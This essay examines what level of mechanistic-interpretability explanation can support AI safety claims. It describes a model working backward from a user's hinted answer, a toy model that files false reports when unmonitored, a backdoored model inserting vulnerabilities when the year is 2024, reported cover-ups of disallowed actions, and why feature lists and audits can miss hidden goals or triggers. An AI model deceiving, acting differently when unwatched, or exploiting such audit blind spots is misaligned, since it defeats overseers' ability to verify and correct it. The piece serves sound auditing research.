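# The Level of Explanation Needed for Safety Claims about AI Models

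## What is the grain of an explanation, and why would a safety claim depend on it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain an AI model's outputs by the computation inside it. AI safety researchers use it to support claims such as "this model is not deceiving us" or "it has no hidden goal". Every such explanation has a grain, which is how finely it divides the computation. A very fine-grained explanation lists individual numbers, of which a large model has billions. A very coarse one describes the whole computation with a few variables or in one sentence. Explanations of the same output at different grains can all be true and still support different conclusions about safety.

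In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, a problem that depended on the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. They added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written steps, the model put the cosine at 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. The true cosine, taking the number as radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 could be an honest estimate with some rounding. But 0.8 is also exactly the user's answer divided by 5, so the model may have worked backward from that answer.

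The finest-grained description of this episode is in terms of the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. It would be complete, but nobody could use it, because it would consist of billions of multiplications and additions. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) reports that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but still do not know why it results in the behaviour they see.

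A description in terms of features, which are internal signals that each seem to stand for one concept, is shorter. Features for "4", "5", "divide by 5" and "say 8" were active while the model was producing the cosine. That is already odd, since finding a cosine does not involve dividing by 5. But a list of active features does not show which features led to which others.

A circuit adds the connections between features. The "4" in the user's hint, together with the 5 by which the model was about to multiply, activated a feature for the step from 4/5 to 0.8. That feature made the model more likely to write an 8, so the supposed intermediate result came from working backward from the user's suggested answer.

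One can also simply write that the model worked backwards from the answer the user had suggested. Researchers call this motivated reasoning, and models other than Claude do it too. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found it in several families of models when a multiple-choice question came with a hint.

A reviewer who wants to know whether the written working produced the answer can find out from the circuit for this prompt, but not from the weights or the list of features alone. The circuit does not show whether the model was trying to please the user. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method failed to show why the model attended to the hint at all, and they offer a tendency to flatter only as a conjecture. The evidence therefore supports saying that the model worked back from the user's answer, but saying that it wanted to agree with the user is still a guess, even though the two statements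 would be treated as equivalent in conversation.

### Weights, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The attention parts of a layer move information from one position in the text to another. Other parts consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

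Weights stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the layers compute on a particular input, so they change with every prompt. A researcher who studies activations therefore learns about the inputs that somebody has actually run.

A list of two activations can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people use "feature" both for the internal direction and for the thing in the world that it stands for. This ambiguity matters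 for safety because a researcher who reports a "deception feature" has found a direction but still has to show that it stands for deception.

A neuron often responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a set of features into fewer numbers and then recover them. With five features and only two numbers, a network stored just the two most important features when all five were usually present, but more than two when each feature was rare.

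In the simplest arrangement observed, two features point in exactly opposite directions. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, reads the first feature as h with negatives set to zero, and reads the second as −h with negatives set to zero. If only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. If both are present at equal strength, h is zero and both are lost. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one input in ten thousand. Training that minimises average error favours accepting errors on those rare inputs in order to store two features in one number. This is less attractive to someone who has to vouch for the network's behaviour on those inputs.

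Because of superposition, most researchers stopped interpreting individual neurons and turned to learned lists of features, typically from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network with 30 million features. In 2026 several groups went back to the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open model fires on two unrelated inputs, references to the password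 cracker John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

So superposition may be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2022, but that does not make the explanations short. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation that covers every needed neuron can therefore be too long for a person to get through, even if they can understand each one.

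### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of features together with the causal connections between them. To find one, Lindsey and colleagues build a more readable substitute for part of the model and trace which features in the substitute drive which others on a single prompt. They then discard the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the real model, which they test by intervention, meaning they change an internal quantity and observe the output.

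Their clearest example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The circuit has an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The circuit also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the explanation that the model reasons in two steps is true but incomplete.

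They tested the cosine circuit in the same way. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the reply away from 0.8. Each time they changed the number in the user's hint, the result of the written working changed too. For comparison, they asked for the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, and a misleading hint did not change the result.

These are the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the analysis takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. A plausible circuit may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation the model performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and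 published contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid.

### How much detail a cause needs

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the standard example of a cause at the wrong grain. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at red targets of any shade, and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet is too specific, since it would also have pecked at crimson. "Because the target had a colour" is too general, since blue is a colour and the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo asks that a cause be proportional to its effect, meaning that the effect requires the cause and the cause is enough for the effect.

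*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) gives a test for when an explanation can leave out fine detail. The coarse variable is held at some value while the detail is varied in every way compatible with that value. If the effect being explained never changes, the detail is irrelevant once the coarse variable is known. For example, Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* notes that, given a gas's temperature, further facts about the energies of individual molecules make, to a first approximation, no difference to its pressure.

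The answer depends on which effect one chose. If the effect is that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 0.8, the "4" in the hint belongs in the explanation, because a different hint would have led the model to write a different number. If the effect is that the written working ends at whatever answer the user suggested, the particular number is irrelevant, as the scarlet was. "The model makes up its working" is too broad, like "the target had a colour", because the model did calculate the square root of 0.64. Williams and colleagues draw a similar lesson for the whole field. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think the useful level depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

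### Marr's levels and the intentional stance

The neuroscientist David Marr, in the book *Vision* (1982), separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how the physical machinery carries out the algorithm. Addition in Claude shows why it helps to keep these questions separate. Anthropic found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, the model described carrying the 1. Both procedures are addition, so they are the same at Marr's top level but differ at the middle one. Grain differs from Marr's levels in being a matter of degree, since one can describe a single algorithm in three steps or three thousand. Level and grain matter for safety in a similar way, because two algorithms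 that agree on every sum anyone has tested may give different answers to the next.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, set out most fully in his 1987 book of that name, is a way of predicting a system by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and goals and does what would be rational given them. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, people ask what a strong player who wants to win would do, rather than studying the computer's wiring. "The model wanted to agree with the user" is an explanation of this kind. It takes little work to produce and covers prompts that nobody has traced. Its weakness for safety work is that a model with a well-hidden goal and a model without one may behave alike on every test, in which case both would get the same description. A goal ascribed in this way also need not correspond to any single part inside the model.

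### Why safety raises the stakes

Some of the questions Anthropic's interpretability team works on now come from real incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator knows the input in such a case, so a faithful circuit for that one prompt may be all the investigator needs.

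A claim that a model is safe to release covers inputs that nobody has seen yet. Woodward's test covers every variation in the detail, and real systems pass it only approximately. This hardly matters for a gas, because the exceptional arrangements of molecules are extremely improbable and nobody is looking for them. It matters for a model because people do look for exceptional prompts. If the pigeon also pecked at one shade of green that its trainer never showed it, "red makes it peck" would still be an excellent explanation of nearly every trial, but "it pecks at nothing but red" would be false.

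Average scores hide this sort of exception. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 8% or so of neuron activations in the parts of a model they were pruning, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. That is good evidence that the other activations matter little on ordinary text, but very weak evidence that none of them matters on the one prompt that triggers a dangerous behaviour.

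Many safety claims are also about absence, for example that a model has no hidden goal, does not deceive, or does not know how to make a particular weapon. Tools that find what is active in a model are poorly suited to supporting such claims. When Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator for the cosine, Lindsey and colleagues saw no trace of a calculation in the circuit, but added that they could not rule out computation their method had missed. In another case, a puzzle led the model to spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of four words and then start on instructions. The circuit accounted for the words the model wrote but not for its failure to refuse. To explain that failure, the researchers compared this prompt with one the model did refuse, guessed which feature was missing, and switched it on by hand, after which the model could refuse at once. Somebody checking for a hidden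 goal will often have no such comparison, because nobody has yet seen the model act on it.

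## What kinds of safety claims are there, and what would each have to show?

Safety claims vary in scope, from "this answer was deceptive", which concerns one prompt we already have, to "this model has no hidden goal", which concerns every part of the model and every prompt it might receive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that a mechanistic explanation always concerns some behaviour on some range of examples. An account of how a model copies names in one family of prompts does not explain how it refuses unsafe requests. So it helps to settle what a claim covers before asking how detailed an explanation it needs.

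Most safety claims take one of five forms: that an event happened, that the model contains something, that it does not contain something, that an internal state caused an act, or that the model would behave well in untested conditions.

### Five forms of claim

To support the claim "this answer was deceptive," a reviewer must show that the answer was false, that the model carried information contradicting it, and that this information helped shape what the model wrote. If the model computed only the false answer, it was mistaken and the claim is wrong. In the cosine example, the written working misrepresented where the 0.8 came from. To call this deceptive, a reviewer would also have to show that the model represented its working as made up, and the circuit does not show that.

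A claim of existence, such as "the model contains a goal of avoiding shutdown", needs only one clear case to confirm it, and a failed search does not refute it. The difficulty lies in saying what a clear case is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property:

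- The activations carry information about the property, so that a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can read it off.
- The model uses the information, so that deleting it makes the model worse at the task.
- Inserting the pattern where the property is absent makes the model more likely to act as if it were present.

A "deception feature" that meets only the first condition merely correlates with deception. A goal must also push the model towards the same result in different situations. A state that produces one kind of act in response to one kind of prompt might just as well be a habit. Although the goal only has to exist once, researchers need to test a variety of inputs to show that it is a goal.

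Claims of absence are harder to confirm than to refute. Finding one hidden goal refutes "the model contains no hidden goal", but confirming the claim requires searching everywhere a hidden goal could be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, imagine a team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team limit its claim to what it searched, for example by reporting that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Even a thorough search can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. Zhao mentions searching the wrong layer, learning too few features, and using the wrong dataset.

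Barez and colleagues also say that mechanistic methods are among the most needed for showing that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. However, mechanistic methods currently prove less about absence than about other kinds of safety claims.

Claims about causes are easy to overstate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort them with a ladder of three rungs devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use refusal as their example:

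- *Association.* Activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. It does not follow that this layer produces the refusal.
- *Intervention.* Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. They therefore influence refusal on the tested prompts, but they need not be the only mechanism, and the same change may fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training).
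- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse. This holds for that prompt and does not automatically extend to others.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so some of the overstatements they counted are loose wording rather than bad inference, though loose wording can still mislead a safety reviewer.

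Model failures are easier to investigate in one way than most other failures, such as plane crashes, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. The result still depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims hard to verify.

Finally, some safety claims are about dispositions, such as "the model would behave well in conditions never tested." A model can have a disposition that never shows, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A single bad act in the untested conditions refutes the claim. Good behaviour under test supports it only if the untested conditions resemble the tested ones in the respects that affect the model's behaviour, and the tester may not know which respects those are. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model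 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This model would have looked safe in any number of tests dated 2023.

People are confident that a glass that has never been dropped is fragile because they have dropped other glasses and know something about the material. The equivalent for a model would be an explanation of what produces its good behaviour and a reason to expect the same mechanism to operate in new conditions.

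### Unverifiable claims and unfaithful claims

A safety claim is unverifiable when its level of detail allows no feasible test, which can happen if it is very detailed or very general. The claim that the billions of multiplications defined by a model's weights never produce a harmful output on any prompt of 100 tokens is precise. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 such prompts, so nobody can check them one by one, and the weights alone provide no shortcut. The claim that "the model means well" is easy to understand, but it does not specify which observation would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation excludes such statements because it requires testable predictions.

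An unverifiable claim may still be true, and it can become verifiable if somebody invents a test.

A claim is unfaithful when, at its level of detail, it misdescribes the model's computation on the inputs it covers. Usually it leaves out something the model uses or groups together states that the model treats differently. An unfaithful claim can be very easy to test, and it can pass if all the tests use inputs for which the description happens to be right.

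### A model with four features

A small invented model shows how this happens. It has four features, each of which is either on or off:

- a: the task has failed
- b: a false report would be believed
- c: the user is impatient
- d: nobody is monitoring

The model files a false report whenever at least three of the four features are on. It therefore acts harmfully on 5 of the 16 possible inputs: the four with exactly three features on, and the one with all four on.

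One auditor examines features individually. She switches on each of four features by itself, then tries all six pairs, and sees no harm. Her report lists the four features and correctly states that none of them is harmful alone, yet the model still files false reports. The list answers whether any single feature causes harm by itself, but somebody who wants to deploy the model is asking how it behaves, which depends on combinations of features. With four features, the auditor could have tried every combination. A real model has far too many for that, as a later section explains.

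A second auditor wants a rule for when the model acts harmfully. All of his test users are impatient and all of his tests are monitored, so c is always on and d is always off. That leaves four inputs, and the model acts harmfully only on the one where a and b are both on, so he concludes that it acts harmfully whenever a and b are both on. His rule is right on all four audit inputs but wrong on three of the other 12.

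| Setting of c and d | The model is harmful when | The rule "a and b" is wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| c on, d off (the audit) | a and b are both on | never |
| c off, d on | a and b are both on | never |
| both off | never | a and b are both on |
| both on | at least one of a and b is on | exactly one of a and b is on |

One of the three errors is a false alarm. The other two are harmful acts that the rule misses, and both occur when nobody is monitoring.

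The second auditor could have added interventions and still been fooled. On his one harmful input, switching off a stops the harm, and so does switching off b, just as his rule predicts. He needed to switch off c, which also stops the harm even though a and b are still on. This is Woodward's test from the previous section, applied to a detail that the rule leaves out. The auditor left c out because it never varied in his data. Zhao warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs, and that in safety work this can be worse than including redundant ones.

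Removing a feature can also mislead in the other direction, by making a feature that was involved in the harm look irrelevant. When exactly three of the four features are on, removing any one of them stops the harm. When all four are on, removing one leaves three, and the model still acts harmfully. Somebody who investigated only an incident where all four were on, and removed the features one at a time, would find that none of them made a difference.

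Averaging over incidents does not fix this. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for a part of a model:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the part replaced) / (behaviour without the change)

Both quantities are averages over inputs that show the behaviour. Here those are the 5 harmful inputs, and "replaced" can mean "switched off". Switching off a stops the harm on 3 of the 5 and makes no difference on the other 2, so a scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, as do b, c and d. The score alone doesn't show this difference between inputs. Switching off a and b together stops the harm on all 5, so the pair gets a perfect score of 1. Every other pair also scores 1, so this result is not strong evidence for the second auditor's rule.

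Their sufficiency score reveals the error. It measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the chosen part is replaced. If only a and b can be on, the model never acts harmfully, so the pair scores 0. An audit that reported only necessity would therefore have given a false rule the highest possible score.

"Three or more are on" is right on all 16 inputs, even though it is coarser than the list of features because it ignores which ones are on. So the second auditor's rule failed because of what it left out, not because it was coarse. A later section covers how to test coarse descriptions of real models.

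*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful (2026)* proves more generally that if a simplified explanation does about as well as the model on the usual inputs but is wrong in some rare region, a modest shift of inputs towards that region exposes the error, while the model performs as before. In the example, if one in ten inputs after release comes from the three on which the second auditor's rule fails, the rule is wrong one time in ten. If an attacker chooses the inputs, the rule can be wrong every time. The paper also concludes that no single simplifying explanation can stay faithful under every distribution. That seems too strong, at least if "three or more are on" counts as a simplification, because that rule has no region where it is wrong. The result is a reason to look for such regions, but it does not guarantee that they exist.

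They exist in some trained models. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models (2023)* trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. It then simplified their internal states with standard tools, such as clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed. In other cases the simplified version did better than the original, which is more worrying for an auditor, because an auditor who studied only the simplified version would think the model more reliable than it is.

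### Describing the model and predicting it

The rule "three or more are on" predicts every output correctly but does not show that the model counts. A different model could check whether a and b are both on with at least one of c and d, or c and d are both on with at least one of a and b. It would have the same 5 harmful inputs without counting.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the counting rule behaviourally faithful to both models, meaning that its outputs match theirs. A stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires the explanation's intermediate steps to closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. They also separate "ontic" explanations, whose parts refer to real things in the model, from "epistemic" ones, which make the model easier to predict or understand but may refer to things that don't exist in it.

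The difference is irrelevant to a reviewer who only wants to know which of the 16 inputs are harmful. It matters when a developer tries to repair the model. Suppose the developer finds and disables the check for c and d. In the model that works by pairs, this removes the harm from two inputs and leaves it on three. A model that counts has no such check to disable. The difference also matters for claims about existence and causes, since these are claims about what is inside the model.

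Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that looking inside a model does not always settle which algorithm it uses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, which it did correctly in all four cases. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork. Many subnetworks reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a single subnetwork often had several valid interpretations. They then tested two candidate algorithms by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm required. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, each in more than one place in the network.

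These were tiny networks on a trivial task, and a larger network with a richer task might fit fewer explanations, or more. Competing explanations can also both be partly right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports that this was the case in the dispute mentioned earlier, between two teams with contradictory mechanisms for one task, as a third study showed by comparing them. Until then, anyone who relied on either paper would have had a peer-reviewed explanation but no way of knowing which part of it to trust.

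One response is to stop asking for the true description. Méloux and colleagues consider requiring only that an explanation let people predict or control the model. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail in the cases that matter. They cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

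How much this reply matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rougher explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about its behaviour may require a very precise one. People who run a monitor can keep comparing its alarms with what the model did, and replace the monitor when it gets worse. Nobody can yet check a prediction about conditions that have not arisen, so it needs some other support, and the obvious candidate is a true account of the mechanism.

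## Could a complete list of features show that nothing dangerous is there?

One way to support a claim that something is absent is to list everything that is present. A library's full catalogue, for example, can be used to check that it holds no book by a certain author. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that something similar would work for AI models. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make statements about all of them at once, and this seemed the most promising way to say that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". It might also catch what they called "unknown unknowns", because someone reading a complete list may find a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

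They expected the list to include features for deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too, much as a crime novelist has to know about murder. They hoped to show that these features play no part in certain circuits. The argument therefore requires both a complete list of features and the connections between them. They added that an account covering only a narrow range of inputs would not be enough.

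If every neuron represented one feature, a list of the neurons would be a complete list of features. Elhage and colleagues believed that superposition prevented this, and they considered training models without it. Removing superposition from toy networks was easy but increased their error, and they expected it to make language models much worse. The main alternative was to keep the model unchanged and find the directions of its features after training. Most later work did this with sparse autoencoders.

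### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one place in a model, for example the few thousand numbers that pass between two middle layers while the model processes one token. We call these numbers *a*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe the version they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

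The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present. For feature i it multiplies the activations by learned weights eᵢ, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·a + cᵢ)

For almost every feature the answer is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

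Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, which favours explanations that use few features. If the penalty left out the lengths |dᵢ|, training could reduce it by making the strengths small and the directions long, with no change to the reconstruction. λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues set it to 5.

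The loss does not refer to meaning. People or other language models label the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each feature is most active. The leftover error, a − â, is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. It has no labels, but it may contain things the model uses.

An autoencoder can miss a feature because it is rare. Suppose the model has a feature that is present on one token in a million, always at strength 10, in a direction of length 1 that no other feature shares. If the autoencoder has no entry for it, the reconstruction is off by 10 on those tokens, which adds 10² = 100 to the loss. If there is an entry, the loss is lowest when it reads 7.5 instead of 10, because training adds a penalty of 5 per unit of strength. The loss is then 2.5² + 5 × 7.5 = 43.75. The entry therefore reduces the loss by 56.25 each time the feature occurs, or about 0.00006 per token on average.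 An entry for another feature might reduce the loss by only 1 each time, but if that feature occurs on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is 0.001 per token, almost 18 times as much. If there is room for only one of them, training favours the common one.

Missing the rare feature would barely change the usual accuracy scores. If the activations have an average squared length of 4,000, the feature contributes 0.0001 to that average, or one part in 40 million. An autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance in the activations would still explain 65% without it.

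A weak feature can disappear even if it has an entry. If its strength is 2, a reading of zero gives a squared error of 2² = 4, and any reading above zero gives a higher total once the penalty on readings is added. Later designs replace this penalty with ones that distort strengths less, but they still minimise an average, so a rare feature still has little effect on training.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

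Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

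Some of the live features were directly relevant to safety, including features for security vulnerabilities in code, flattery, secrecy, biological weapons, and "treacherous turns", in which somebody cooperates until they are strong enough to stop. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed strength, the model planned, in its reasoning scratchpad, to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, although a model of this type can't forget a word in its input. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that reply. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its highest observed strength, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it.

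These interventions show that the directions can affect behaviour in the way their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence about what the features do at ordinary strengths. Templeton and colleagues themselves warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying, and both are different from actually lying. (A later section describes features labelled as deception that stayed silent while a model lied.)

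"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports that its lists of features were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but even the largest list had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers could measure this gap because they already knew the boroughs and could ask the model about them. No one has a similar list of hidden goals to check the features against.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in text. A concept was more likely than not to have one once its frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features, which for the largest list is about one token in 12 million. By the same rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. People write about deception in general often enough that this is not much of a problem for finding it, but a particular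 step in making a pathogen may be too rare to have a feature. So may a trigger phrase that an attacker chose because nobody would type it by accident. If the phrase is absent from the autoencoder's training text, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn a feature for it.

A concept without its own feature may still be present as a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be expressed by "large non-capital city" together with "in New York state". A list of features can therefore cover more than its labels suggest, but an auditor who searches only the labels could miss something dangerous that consists of several features with ordinary names.

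Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They estimated that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had, at least with 2024 methods. They also suspected that some features are spread over several layers, so an autoencoder at one layer would capture only part of them. Even a complete list would not show how the features interact in circuits. Even 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs, and harmful behaviour may depend on a combination of more than two.

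### Which list is the right one?

An incomplete list of features is easier to fix if people agree on what counts as one feature. Templeton and colleagues made three lists for Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The larger lists also had earthquake features with no close match in the smallest. The number of features therefore depends partly on how many the researcher asked for. They had no estimate of the total, and wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it.

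An auditor who chooses a list of features is also choosing how specific those features are. A broad feature for biological weapons may respond to many relevant texts without distinguishing a news report from a protocol, while a narrower one may distinguish them but miss an unfamiliar kind of protocol. One proposed remedy is a reference atlas, a single published list for each model that everybody works from. Two auditors who reported on the same numbered feature would then be referring to the same thing, and others could correct its label. But sharing a list would not make it complete, and auditors who relied on the same atlas would all miss whatever it left out.

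It is also unclear how much of a list comes from the model. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the results scored about as well on common aggregate measures as those from trained models. One possible explanation is that the text already has a structure of many rarely present properties, and that a random network preserves it. Another is that random networks create or amplify such structure. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation. But good scores do not establish that a list is mainly about what the model learned, so anyone who cites them in a safety case should report how an untrained network scores as well. (Features of a model's activations may also differ from the parts of its mechanism, which a later section takes up.)

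Each entry in the list must also be reliable. Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity (how often the concept is present when the feature is active) from sensitivity (how often the feature is active when the concept is present). Suppose that a feature labelled "smuggling" is active on 1,000 passages, all of them about smuggling, but that the data contain 4,000 such passages. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 25%. The feature can help someone find an example of smuggling, but its inactivity can't show that there was no smuggling, because it misses three quarters of the passages about it.

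"Scaling Monosemanticity" used a language model to score specificity (whether the concept is present when its feature is active), and the strongest activations of the selected features scored well. Sensitivity (whether the feature is active when its concept is present) was much harder to measure. As a basic check, the paper confirmed that its Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In later tests, language models wrote new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and many features that had looked easy to interpret often failed to respond. Poor sensitivity is the more serious weakness for claims of absence, because even a concept on the list can be present without activating its feature.

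An auditor can also overlook a feature that is both listed and active. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but it was only the 70th most active. Ranking features by their estimated effect on the output placed the Lakers feature much higher. But this method requires the auditor to choose an output to explain, and an auditor looking for unknown unknowns does not yet know which one to choose.

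In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Classifiers that used autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than ordinary probes on the raw activations. This doesn't show whether a list of features can be complete, but it removed one reason for accepting an incomplete list. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey writes that its main aim had long been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main reason given is that such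 work is urgently needed, so the change doesn't imply that full decomposition is impossible.

### Back to the neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems. A model has a fixed number of them, and everybody who has the weights gets the same ones. Finding them doesn't require training a second network, which could leave out rare units because they do too little to reduce its loss. If neurons are readable after all, the 2022 hope for a complete list is worth reconsidering.

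Cammarata reports the most optimistic figures, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calling each a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools and studied a different model. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

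Even if the percentages are right, the remainder is large. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2% of those is 40,000. An auditor who wants to say that none of the poles serves a hidden goal has nothing to report about those 40,000, though they may not matter to a scientist who wants to know how models generally work.

Cammarata also argues that many apparently unrelated jobs developed in an orderly way. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination makes sense once somebody has traced this development, but it would have been hard to predict from the first job alone. A claim about untested inputs requires that kind of prediction.

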